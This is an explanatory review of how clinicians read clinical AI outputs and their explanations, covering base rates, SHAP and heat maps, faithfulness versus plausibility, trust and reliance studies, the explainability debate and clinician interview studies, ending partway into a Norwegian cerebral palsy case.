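# How Clinicians Interpret AI Outputs and Explanations, and Who Answers for Them

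## What clinicians receive from an AI system and what they do with it

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) systems take information about a patient, such as a scan or a typed case history, and return an output, which may be a risk of sepsis, a mark on a mammogram or a list of possible diagnoses. Many systems also provide an explanation of how they produced the output. A doctor, nurse or other clinician then decides whether to act on it. Researchers study how clinicians interpret AI outputs, when they wrongly follow them, and who answers for the result.

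The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed US physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question about AI use, 72% reported at least one of 17 uses in their practice, though only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives a figure of 81% because it also counts the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered.

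Most machines used in medicine deliver measurements. A laboratory analyser, for example, gives a potassium level, and the clinician works out what it means. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that AI systems instead supply an interpretation, which feeds directly into the clinician's reasoning. He therefore argues for testing the clinician and the system together, because a model's accuracy alone does not show how well a clinician will reason with it.

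### From a suspicion to a decision

Diagnosis usually starts with a short list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms, called the differential diagnosis. The clinician gives each condition a rough pre-test probability, based on how common it is among similar patients and on the history and examination. A test result then raises or lowers this to a post-test probability. If that is enough to establish the diagnosis, the search stops. Otherwise, it becomes the starting point for another test. *Proposing the ValvUS approach*, an article on heart valve disease, describes this sequence. The probability a doctor needs before acting depends on the treatment that would follow. A doctor will give antibiotics for suspected meningitis at a fairly low probability, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

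Developers mostly describe an AI system by its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Developers calculate both from patients whose condition is already known, but a clinician with a flagged patient does not yet know whether the patient has the disease.

Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 5% of the patients it screens have the disease. Among 1,000 patients, 50 have the disease and the system flags 45 of them. The other 950 do not have it, and the system wrongly flags 95. That makes 140 flags, of which 45 are right, or about 32%. The same result follows from the likelihood ratio, which expresses how much a positive result multiplies the odds of disease:

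- likelihood ratio of a flag = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9
- odds before the flag = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053
- odds after the flag ≈ 0.053 × 9 ≈ 0.47
- probability after the flag ≈ 0.47 ÷ 1.47 ≈ 32%

Of the 860 patients without a flag, 5 (0.6%) have the disease. The system is therefore much better at lowering a suspicion than at confirming one, even though its two headline figures are identical.

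Accuracy close to that of the hypothetical system above is realistic. Sánchez cites a trial of an autonomous system for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in 900 people with diabetes, where sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The chance that a flag is correct also depends heavily on the starting probability of disease. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 69% of the hypothetical system's flags would be correct. *Accuracy of AI-assisted diagnostic tools for Schistosoma haematobium*, a meta-analysis of AI-assisted microscopy for a parasitic infection, reports a similar calculation from pooled data. At a starting probability of 20%, a positive result raises the probability of infection to roughly 66% and a negative result lowers it to around 3%.

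To interpret a flag, a clinician first needs to know how common the disease is among similar patients. The published sensitivity and specificity must also hold locally, and they may not if the hospital's scanner or patients differ from those in the training data. Clinicians can also count the same evidence twice without noticing. If a doctor already suspects sepsis because of a fever and a fast pulse, and the AI system computes its alert from the same signs, the alert adds less evidence than its likelihood ratio suggests. The clinician also has to weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of a needless biopsy or drug, which accuracy figures don't measure.

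Showing a percentage does not remove these difficulties. Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for practising radiologists, warn that a score such as "82% likelihood of malignancy" shows how strongly the model favours an answer, not how reliable that answer is. Some systems also estimate reliability, for instance by comparing several independently trained models. The probability that a large language model (LLM) assigns to its next word is also different from the pre-test probability of a disease, as the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* points out.

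### Kinds of output

Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorted all 1,357 listings of AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published by January 2026. Of these listings, 57.5% were for devices that interpret an image or a physiological signal, such as software that marks a possible fracture on an X-ray. Another 28.0% were for devices that produce risk scores, alerts or predictions, such as programs that move a suspected brain haemorrhage to the top of the radiologist's queue. Devices that help to plan or deliver treatment, such as radiotherapy planning systems, made up 7.7%, those that produce measurements, for instance from a heart ultrasound, made up 5.7%, and those that handle workflow made up 1.1%. Radiology accounted for 76.5% of the listings. These figures count regulatory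 decisions, so a new version of an old product can appear again, and they are a poor guide to how often anyone uses a device.

Clinicians also receive a large volume of AI output as text. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners sent 270 million queries to OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information, between January 2024 and June 2026. Of these queries, 51.9% were about clinical decisions, particularly on treatment and management, and 13.9% were about diagnosis.

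Other systems return a ranked list of diagnoses. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, reports on 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI system's list 84.2% of the time, and the top-ranked one 60.9% of the time. These figures measure agreement with the system, not accuracy. The clinicians could see the list when they chose, so any wrong diagnosis they accepted from it would also count as agreement.

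### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is a proposed answer to why the system produced a particular output. Formally, it is an interpretation of information taken from the model. Clinicians encounter four main kinds of explanation.

Feature attribution lists how much each input pushed the output up or down. The common method, SHAP, uses an idea from cooperative game theory to assign each input its share of the result, based on its estimated effect across many combinations of the other inputs. Suppose the average patient on a ward has a sepsis score of 10 and this patient has 45. The display might show that a high lactate added 25 points, low blood pressure added 15, and a normal temperature subtracted 5. These numbers account for the score, but they do not show whether sepsis caused the high lactate, which is what the doctor wants to know.

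The usual explanation for an AI output on an image is a heat map, a coloured overlay on the regions that influenced the output. A radiologist might see a warm patch over a lung nodule on a chest scan. Grad-CAM, the most familiar method, works backwards from the predicted class to a late layer of the network and estimates which regions contributed most. The overlay is coarse and does not show whether the nodule's size, edge or density mattered. It also does not always highlight the right place. Aktas and colleagues cite a mammography study that checked whether the hottest point of the map fell inside the lesion that experts had outlined. Grad-CAM scored 0.41 and two related methods scored 0.30 and 0.35, where 1 means the point always fell inside.

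A system can also explain by example. It may show a radiologist earlier mammograms with a similar mass and a known diagnosis, much as radiologists compare a new image with cases they remember. The comparison depends on the quality of the stored cases, which may come from a different kind of patient. A related method, the counterfactual explanation, shows how the input would have to differ for the output to change. For example, it might show a smaller, smoother version of the lesion that the system would class as low risk.

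LLMs explain their advice in prose, often in the same passage that gives it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, describes a 25-year-old woman whose clinician had diagnosed only acute rhinitis, an inflammation of the nose. The model pointed to abnormal values in her blood count that indicated anaemia, and suggested iron deficiency. A clinician can quickly check that explanation against the blood count. The same study found major reasoning gaps or misleading information in 24 responses (1.6%), including one that omitted a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. An omission is harder to notice because the rest of the response can still read well.

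All four kinds of explanation can be plausible, meaning that they convince the user, without being faithful, meaning that they accurately describe what the model did. They can also be faithful without being plausible. Aktas and colleagues note that some models for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, learned to recognise the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. For such a model, a heat map centred on the drain would be faithful, though it would look absurd. A radiologist would find a map centred on the collapsed lung reassuring, but it would misrepresent what the model did.

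### Trust and reliance

Trust is a clinician's attitude towards an AI system, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) uses Lee and See's definition of trust as the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Overreliance means following a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one.

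Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice while disregarding information that contradicts it. It is narrower than overreliance, which is judged by the outcome. A doctor who follows a wrong output has relied on the system too much, but has not shown automation bias if nothing in the record contradicts the output. Underreliance is also judged in hindsight. When two in three flags are false, it is sensible for a doctor to doubt a flag, even if that flag turns out to be right.

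Clinicians' attitudes to an AI system are a poor predictor of their behaviour, so the two need to be measured separately. Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists how much they trusted an AI system and recorded how much its advice changed their judgements. Trust predicted the change but explained only 5.8% of the variation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cautions that reliance may vary while clinicians' reported confidence stays the same. Few studies allow a direct comparison. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found only 5 that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together.

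### Why right and wrong outputs need separate counts

Hospitals can easily record adherence, the share of cases in which the clinician's decision matches the AI system's output, but adherence alone is almost useless for judging the quality of those decisions. For example, if an AI system answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, two doctors who each reject 20 of its outputs both have an adherence of 80%. If the first doctor rejects exactly the 20 wrong outputs, she gets every case right. If the second rejects 20 at random, he rejects on average 16 right outputs and 4 wrong ones, and gets 68 cases right.

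The remedy is to count the two groups of cases separately. If p is the share of outputs that are right, then:

**accuracy with AI = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)**

In Küper and colleagues' experiment, each dermatologist judged 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant, saw the AI system's advice, and could then revise the judgement. The researchers made the advice wrong for 5 of the 24 sets and told participants only that the system was about 80% accurate. The table is calculated from the case counts they published.

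| AI advice | Cases | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4,237 (79.2%) | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| Wrong | 1,115 (20.8%) | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| All | 5,352 | 63.9% | 64.9% |

The formula gives 0.792 × 70.5% + 0.208 × 43.9%, or about 65%. The advice raised accuracy by 3 points where it was right and lowered it by 7 points where it was wrong. Right advice was far more common, so the gain slightly outweighed the loss, and the bottom row shows little overall change. If the dermatologists had responded in the same way to a system that was right less than about 69% of the time, the advice would have lowered their overall accuracy.

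The dermatologists did worse on the cases with wrong advice even before they saw the advice, so the gap between 70.5% and 43.9% partly reflects harder images. Only the change within each row, from before the advice to after it, isolates its effect.

Underreliance was the more common error by number of cases. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI system was right, and the dermatologist switched to the correct answer in only 139 (10%). In 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the system was wrong, and the dermatologist gave up the correct answer in 82 (14%). It is uncertain how far this result applies in a clinic, because participants had images on a screen and no patient to examine, and answers near the middle of the scale counted as wrong. Still, an experiment that separates right advice from wrong advice can detect both errors, and only 13 of the 45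 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed separated the two.

### Explanation as a loop

So far the clinician has received one output, perhaps with one explanation, and has accepted or rejected it. Iterative explanation adds rounds of questioning:

**output → question → further information → revised reading → decision**

The middle steps can repeat. For example, an AI system may flag an X-ray for pneumothorax, with a heat map that highlights a chest drain. The radiologist asks whether the system would still flag the image without the drain. The software masks the drain and analyzes the image again, and the pneumothorax score drops sharply. The radiologist now reads the flag as a response to the drain, gives it little weight, and decides from the lung edge on the X-ray, or orders another image if the edge is unclear.

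The third step can produce information about the model or about the patient. Masking the drain gave information about the model, which changed how much the flag should count. A second image would give information about the patient, which changes the probability of disease. An LLM that restates its reasons more fluently may provide neither. Its second answer comes from the same model and usually the same record, so a doctor who treats it as an independent opinion repeats the double-counting error with more confidence.

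Aktas and colleagues list interactive explanations of imaging systems as a future development, but anyone using an LLM through a chat window can already ask follow-up questions. The result of such an exchange depends largely on how the clinician approaches it. Sánchez describes two patterns. In the calibrated pattern, the clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats the output as one piece of evidence and verifies any disagreement. In the uncalibrated pattern, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician settles disagreements by deferring to the system. Sánchez proposes these patterns as the ends of a continuum and has not observed them as types of doctor.

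## Theory: explanations as model evidence plus interpretation

An explanation of an AI output combines information taken from the model with an interpretation of that information, and either can be wrong while the other is right. For example, the calculation behind a heat map may be correct while the usual reading of it ("the system suspects cancer because of this nodule") is false. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) builds a formal account of explanation on this distinction.

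### From the model to the screen

In this account, a model, M, takes an input, x, and returns a prediction, ŷ. For a sepsis system, x might be a patient's age, blood pressure and lactate, and ŷ the risk score. M computes ŷ from x through a chain of steps, such as the layers of a neural network. Training fixes what each step does, but many different chains can produce the same prediction. Rizzo and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes zebras from salmon. Its answers would look the same whether it relied on stripes and gills or on savannas and rivers.

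To explain a prediction, a method called an extractor, ξ, first collects information from the input, the prediction, the model or some combination of them:

**e = ξ(x, ŷ, M)**

The result, e, is the model evidence. Depending on the method, it might be the weights of a regression, the gradients inside a neural network (how sharply the output responds to small internal changes), or a set of extra predictions for slightly altered patients. None of these means anything to a clinician yet. An interpretation, g, supplies the meaning, and the explanation, E, is the result:

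**E = g(e, x, ŷ, M)**

This form applies to questions about one patient, such as why her score is 45. Questions about the model in general, such as which inputs matter most across a ward, require only the evidence and the model, so E = g(e, M). In both cases, g is a hypothesis about how the model uses e, and Rizzo and colleagues require the hypothesis to be testable.

People rarely form such hypotheses carefully. They tend to explain a machine as they would a colleague, by attributing beliefs and intentions to it. A doctor who concludes that "the system was worried about the lactate" is interpreting a calculation as if it were a person's thinking.

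The last component is the interface, which presents E as text, a chart or a coloured image. Rizzo and colleagues assess an interface by how well users understand it, how deeply it answers their question, and how much of the model's working it covers. A chart of only the three largest inputs is easy to understand but covers little. Developers can also write the interpretation for the clinician, as in an experiment that added a clinical interpretation to SHAP charts. Someone then has to answer for that text as well as for the score.

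### Scoring an explanation

Rizzo and colleagues define two quantities for each step of the model. Explanatory potential, ε, is how much of the step the evidence can account for. Faithfulness, φ, is how accurately the interpretation describes what the step does. An explanation needs some of both to be faithful at all. To score a whole explanation, they suggest multiplying the two at each step and adding the results:

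**Φ = Σ ε_i φ_i**

Here Φ is the faithfulness of the explanation, i numbers the steps that the evidence concerns, and Σ means adding up the products for those steps. The table applies the formula to two explanations of a sepsis score, with invented numbers.

| Explanation | Step | Potential (ε) | Faithfulness (φ) | ε × φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| A | 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
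| B | 3 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

Both explanations total 0.38. Explanation A covers much of the model but misdescribes the step it covers most fully, while B covers less but describes it almost perfectly. A clinician who saw only the total could not tell which kind of explanation she had. A's total also includes credit for getting step 2 right, even though the steps form a chain and a serious misreading of step 3 could make the whole explanation useless.

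There is no agreed way yet to put numbers into the formula. Rizzo and colleagues offer it as one possible definition and acknowledge that no metric quantifies explainability and that formal proofs of faithfulness are missing. Researchers have proposed tests of φ, but these differ with the type of explanation.

For a heat map, Rizzo and colleagues relate the other quantity, ε, to the share of the model's parameters that the method examines. That share means little to a clinician, since a layer with 2% of the parameters may determine the output. For SHAP, they suggest using the share of possible nearby inputs for which the method obtained predictions. They note that the number of possible inputs may be infinite. The share would then be zero, and by their own rule no SHAP explanation could be faithful. The formula is more useful as a reminder that an explanation can fail by covering too little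 or by misdescribing what it covers.

### A risk score, a SHAP chart and a heat map

Even a simple linear risk score needs an interpretation. Suppose a score adds 0.2 points for each year of age and 3 points for each mmol/L of lactate. The weights are the model evidence, and they describe the model completely, so explanatory potential is at its maximum. Lactate's weight is 15 times as large as age's, but for an 80-year-old with a lactate of 4, age contributes 16 points and lactate 12. Compared with an average patient who is 75 and has a lactate of 1, the same patient gets 1 extra point for age and 9 for lactate. Which factor matters more therefore depends on whether the clinician wants to know the effect of one unit, the contribution to the total score, or the difference from an average patient.

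Rizzo and colleagues deal with the problem of units by assuming that developers have put all inputs on a common scale. They warn that developers often apply logarithms to clinical measurements, which makes the weights harder to read. In a score based on the logarithm of lactate, a rise from 1 to 2 changes the score as much as a rise from 4 to 8. They also reject the label "intrinsically interpretable" for linear models, because no one has clearly defined what is simple for people to interpret. A model that a practitioner reads easily may be almost opaque to someone without that training.

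With SHAP, the model evidence is a set of predictions for altered versions of the patient. The interpretation is that a simple sum can reproduce the model's behaviour near this patient:

**h = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …**

Here h is the reconstructed score and β₀ is the baseline score. Each other β is the number of points credited to one input, and each z is 1 if the sum includes that input's actual value and 0 if not.

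A SHAP chart can add up exactly to a patient's score and still mislead. Suppose a sepsis model returns 40 when lactate and blood pressure are both abnormal, and 10 otherwise. Using a patient with normal values as the baseline, SHAP splits the 30 extra points equally, so the chart shows 15 for lactate and 15 for blood pressure. Added to the baseline of 10, these give the correct score of 40. A doctor would naturally infer that the score would be 25 if only the lactate were normal, but the model would return 10.

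In a Grad-CAM heat map, the evidence comes from the gradients at a late layer of an image network, and the interpretation is that the areas with the highest values influenced the prediction most. The Grad-CAM paper tested this by covering parts of the image and checking whether the output changed most where the map's values were highest. A map can pass that test without showing how the model used those areas. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other the label "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same, but someone who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing.

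### Faithful, plausible, both or neither

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking users how convincing they find an explanation, but they cannot measure faithfulness that way because users do not know how the model reached its output. An explanation can therefore be plausible, faithful, both or neither, as shown here for an invented sepsis model that relies either on the patient's lactate level or on the hour when a nurse drew the blood.

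| Explanation | Model relied on | Explanation shows | Likely effect on the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | Lactate | Lactate | Weighs the score against the blood result |
| Faithful but implausible | Hour of test | Hour of test | Doubts the score, with good reason |
| Unfaithful but plausible | Hour of test | Lactate | Accepts a score that has a poor basis |
| Unfaithful and implausible | Lactate | Hour of test | May reject a sound score |

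An unfaithful explanation is more dangerous when it is plausible, because the clinician then has no reason to check further. An implausible one may prompt a check because it looks odd, but it can also do harm by causing underreliance.

Some convincing explanations have turned out to be unfaithful. Many language models assign "attention weights" to the words they process, and researchers commonly read these as each word's importance to the output. Rizzo and colleagues report that later tests contradicted this reading. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. A developer who chooses between explanation methods by asking doctors which they prefer would not detect either problem.

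### Evidence about the model or about the patient

In medicine, "evidence" usually means information about the patient's condition, such as a culture result or a shadow on a scan, but a heat map is evidence about the model. Clinicians may understandably confuse the two, because the colours lie on the patient's image, where a colleague might have circled a lesion.

Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a study of Alzheimer's disease that shows why the distinction matters. Shad and colleagues trained three neural networks to sort brain scans into four classes, from no dementia to moderate dementia, and each network was right more than 82% of the time. They then applied LIME, which approximates a complex model around a single case with a simpler one. The regions LIME marked as relevant overlapped between the networks, but it also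 marked different additional regions for each.

Those marks are compatible as evidence about the three networks, since models can reach similar accuracy using different image features. They would conflict if they were evidence about where the disease shows in the brain. LIME's approximation may also have caused some of the differences. Hildt finds the result counterintuitive because a doctor would expect every explanation to point to the regions that medicine associates with Alzheimer's disease. That expectation is reasonable for a diagnosis, but a model trained only to match labels can rely on other regions.

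The same ambiguity affects attempts to grade heat maps. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports on the first comparison of such maps with human experts across several chest X-ray findings, in which the maps consistently located abnormalities less well than radiologists did. This is a good reason not to use heat maps to locate disease, but it does not establish that the maps were unfaithful, because the models may have been using something other than the abnormality, as in the chest drain example. The mammography scores that Aktas and colleagues cite have the same limitation.

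### Testing an interpretation

If an interpretation is a hypothesis, a clinician can test it. In the SHAP chart from the invented sepsis example, lactate accounted for 15 of the patient's 40 points. The doctor asks what the score would be if the lactate were normal and everything else stayed the same. On the simple reading, it should be 25. The recalculated score is 10, so that reading is wrong.

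A better hypothesis is that the model adds points only when lactate and blood pressure are both abnormal. If so, returning lactate to its original value and setting blood pressure to normal instead should also give 10, which the doctor can check with one more query. After two rounds she knows something she could not have learned from the original chart, which is that the score depends on the combination and an error in either measurement would invalidate it.

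Such a test depends on the altered patient being realistic. Some combinations of values hardly ever occur together, and a model's output for a patient unlike any in its training data may be meaningless. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, note that SHAP is also vulnerable to this problem and repeat the advice to exclude unrealistic cases from its calculations.

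The test also does not show whether a treatment would work. Even if the score is lower with a normal lactate, bringing the lactate down might not help the patient, since lactate can be a sign of the illness and not its cause. Cinà and colleagues point out that an explanation has a causal meaning only if the model itself is causal, and most prediction models only record associations.

### Must medical AI be explainable?

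The demand for explanations predates current systems. In *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017) argued that doctors must be able to retrace a machine's decision on demand, particularly if the machine sometimes overrules them. Hatherley and colleagues list three worries behind the demand. A doctor who cannot follow a system's reasoning may have no justification for accepting its output. She may also fail to notice that it discriminates against some patients. And if she disagrees with it, she has no rational way to resolve the disagreement.

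Not everyone accepts that these worries call for explanations. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications from 25 journals and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They identify two figureheads, Floridi, who wants explainability to become a fifth principle of biomedical ethics, and London, a philosopher who puts accuracy first.

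London argues that medicine already relies on treatments it cannot explain. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades because it worked, without knowing how. On this view, careful testing is what protects patients, and a hospital that prefers a less accurate system because it is easier to understand will miss diagnoses it could have made. This argument has considerable force because past medical theories have often been wrong.

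The best reply is that drug trial results carry over to new hospitals more reliably than tests of AI systems do. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic retinopathy that outperformed ophthalmologists during development. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the model could not grade. Blackman and Veerapen argue that doctors can detect such problems by comparing their own patients and conditions with those in the training data. But an explanation would not have improved the lighting, so the Thai case supports local testing more than it supports explanations.

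A well-known pneumonia model is a stronger example of why explanations are useful. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals treated them aggressively in intensive care and more of them survived. London replies that the prediction may be correct for patients who receive standard care, and that a model with full information about treatment would learn how dangerous asthma is without it. Both points are fair, but validation against past records would have confirmed the model's accuracy without showing that it was unsafe for deciding whom to send home. A trial in which the model guided admissions could have revealed the danger, but only by exposing patients to it. Someone who looked at how the model used asthma could have spotted the problem beforehand. Cinà and colleagues argue more generally that validation and explanation are not alternatives, and that explanations can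 help developers discard implausible models before a trial.

That use of explanation concerns the model as a whole. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, object to explanations of individual outputs. As Cinà and colleagues summarize the argument, users usually cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient and fall back on intuition. *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems instead.

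Cinà and colleagues answer that the objection applies mainly to images. A pixel means nothing by itself, so when a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised a kidney. Glucose and body mass index do have a meaning. If an explanation shows that a model treated a laboratory result as harmless and the doctor finds that result alarming, she has a specific reason to distrust the output. This reply narrows the objection but doesn't remove it, because a doctor may know what lactate is and still misread the 15 points assigned to it.

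Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations on different grounds. They accept that these explanations only approximate a model, but argue that an approximation can still help users predict how the output will change with the input. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations did help users do this. They add that people also rely on the reasons human experts give, even when those reasons do not match how the experts reached a judgement.

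One of their own examples weakens the comparison with humans. A manager rejects a proposal for lack of money, although his real concern is his own position. Lack of money is a good reason, but he would still refuse if money became available. An unfaithful explanation of an AI output has the same defect, because it fails to predict what would change the decision. A post-hoc explanation is therefore good enough if it correctly predicts how the changes a clinician cares about would affect the decision, which developers could check before releasing it.

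Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly. She argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model, making the model unnecessary, and that any other explanation misrepresents the model in some way. If an explanation matches the model's output in 90% of cases, the user does not know whether the present case is among the other 10%. Even an explanation that matches every output can be unfaithful, because it may rely on inputs that the model never used.

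She also argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful measurements. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. The extra inputs also create more chances for data-entry errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

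Readable models also let a doctor see what a score leaves out, such as pregnancy, and adjust for it. She can check whether the score already includes the signs that made her suspicious, and so avoid counting them twice.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that readable models are a subset of all possible models, and the best member of a subset cannot outperform the best member of the whole set. A rule that requires explainability can therefore reduce accuracy but never increase it. This is true of the best possible models, but developers have limited time and imperfect data, so the models they build fall short of the best possible. Rudin reports that when she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, accuracy varied by at most 1% between algorithms, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. Her experience is relevant to hospitals because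 their records have similar faults.

Rudin's advice is harder to follow for images and text. She believes that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but she concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images. No clinician could read through an LLM the way she might read a three-rule score. Cinà and colleagues recommend a simple model whenever possible, which is sensible for risk scores but doesn't settle what to do about the systems that clinicians now query in ordinary language.

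In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote suggests judging opacity by whether it prevents a model from working in new settings or impairs the decisions that clinicians and machines make together. By that standard, the need for explanation varies from one tool to another. Cinà and colleagues think that image reconstruction software may need none, whereas a tool that predicts complications may need it so that doctors can assess the reasons for a risk. Blackman and Veerapen's discussion of treatment recommendations raises a difficulty for the second kind of tool. They argue that a clinician who has other knowledge to go on can use an unexplained output alongside it, while one who has none cannot assess an explanation anyway.

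Clinicians often have no firm opinion about a case but know something relevant to it. A doctor may be unsure whether a patient has sepsis but know that the blood sample stood too long before analysis, which can raise the lactate reading. If the explanation shows that lactate accounts for most of the model's score, and a recalculation confirms it, she has good reason to repeat the blood test before acting.

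## Interviews, surveys and observation of clinicians at work with AI

To find out whether clinicians make good use of explanations, such as by repeating a blood test because a SHAP chart highlighted lactate, researchers have interviewed them, watched them with patients, and asked them to think aloud over medical records. These methods can reveal why a clinician accepted or rejected an output and how a tool fits into a working day. They can rarely show whether decisions improved, because the samples are small and most of the studies had no correct answer to check decisions against. Interviews also often ask clinicians to predict how they would use systems they have never worked with, which is a further weakness.

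### What clinicians say they want explained

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands for about half an hour each. The participants came from fields such as general practice, surgery and radiology, and all said their daily work involved very little AI. Before the interview, they received an invented example with three explanations: SHAP feature scores, a counterfactual, and a short set of weighted rules that made up the whole model. Röber and colleagues found that the simplicity of feature scores, which researchers often praise, can make them hard to believe. Some participants also worried about taking responsibility for a decision made with AI, even if they trusted the system enough to use it.

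Other clinicians have been more positive about feature scores. Röber and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tonekaboni and colleagues, who interviewed 10 clinicians already familiar with AI tools. The clinicians valued the scores for drawing attention to relevant facts about the patient, but were less keen on explanations by example, because two patients who look alike can have very different outcomes. In another 2019 study, pathologists wanted to know how readily an AI system called a sample cancerous. This is sensible, because the more readily a system flags samples, the less a flag should raise suspicion of cancer.

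The wording of advice matters too. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) held two online group interviews, each about 35 minutes long, with three resident doctors and four nurses from an intensive care unit in Bristol. One doctor did not want a system to recommend an action at all, preferring to see the data and decide independently. This doctor feared that a list of three options would hide a fourth. Others were more open to advice. A second doctor would trust a list of factors that supported discharge more than a bare statement that the patient could leave. A nurse expected colleagues to accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this".

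The Bristol interviews are stronger evidence that clinicians want the advice they get to come with reasons than that they want data and no advice. Support for the second view comes mainly from one person. No consultants, the most senior doctors, took part.

The group also described information that a computer system cannot have. A doctor said that judging whether a patient can leave intensive care means standing at the end of the bed and looking. For example, a patient with delirium may need constant attention to stay safe, but the recorded measurements may not show the delirium. An explanation can only list inputs that the model received, so even a faithful one would omit it.

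Clinicians seem to care less than developers might expect about whether an explanation is faithful. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. The researchers showed each participant a prototype that warned up to eight hours ahead that a patient was likely to deteriorate. For each of two real cases, two explanation methods each gave their own list of the three main factors behind the same alert. In the first case, one method ranked first the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while the other left it out. In the second, both methods included the vital sign but ranked it differently.

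These conflicts did not trouble the participants much. Six of the 14 trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and 12 regarded an explanation as a prompt to review the patient. A senior nurse would take a warning seriously even with a poor explanation, because the staff would have to find the cause anyway. This attitude is reasonable for an alert that only sends someone to the bedside, but it would be riskier if the explanation guided treatment. One senior doctor made this distinction, trusting the system to list patients to see first but not to choose drugs or doses.

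Every alert in the scenarios was correct, which limits how far the result applies to practice. At the bedside, clinicians don't yet know whether an alert is correct, and an odd explanation may be the only sign that it is wrong. Participants also judged explanations largely by whether they matched their own view of the patient. Twelve named such a match as a source of trust, and a neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". A match makes an explanation plausible, but a plausible explanation can still be unfaithful to how the model reached its output.

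Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a system is new and less once clinicians know it well. This is a reasonable forecast, but they did not observe the change, since they interviewed each participant only once and none had experience with AI-driven decision support.

### Cerebral palsy and the five-second graph

Developers of a Norwegian AI system found that clinicians can say little in advance about the explanations they need. The system estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lifelong disorder of movement, from a three-minute video. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of the system's developers and three hospital clinicians. Sporsem observed the clinicians at work for 73 hours, and the researchers also interviewed the developers and sat in on their meetings.

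No laboratory test or other biomarker can identify cerebral palsy early. Specialists instead watch how an infant moves, which one described as forming a gut feeling. They usually cannot diagnose the condition confidently until the child is between one and two years old. The study included nine infants, all at raised risk because of complications in pregnancy or at birth. The developers could show clinicians the AI output only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, so it could change how they saw a case but not that first decision.

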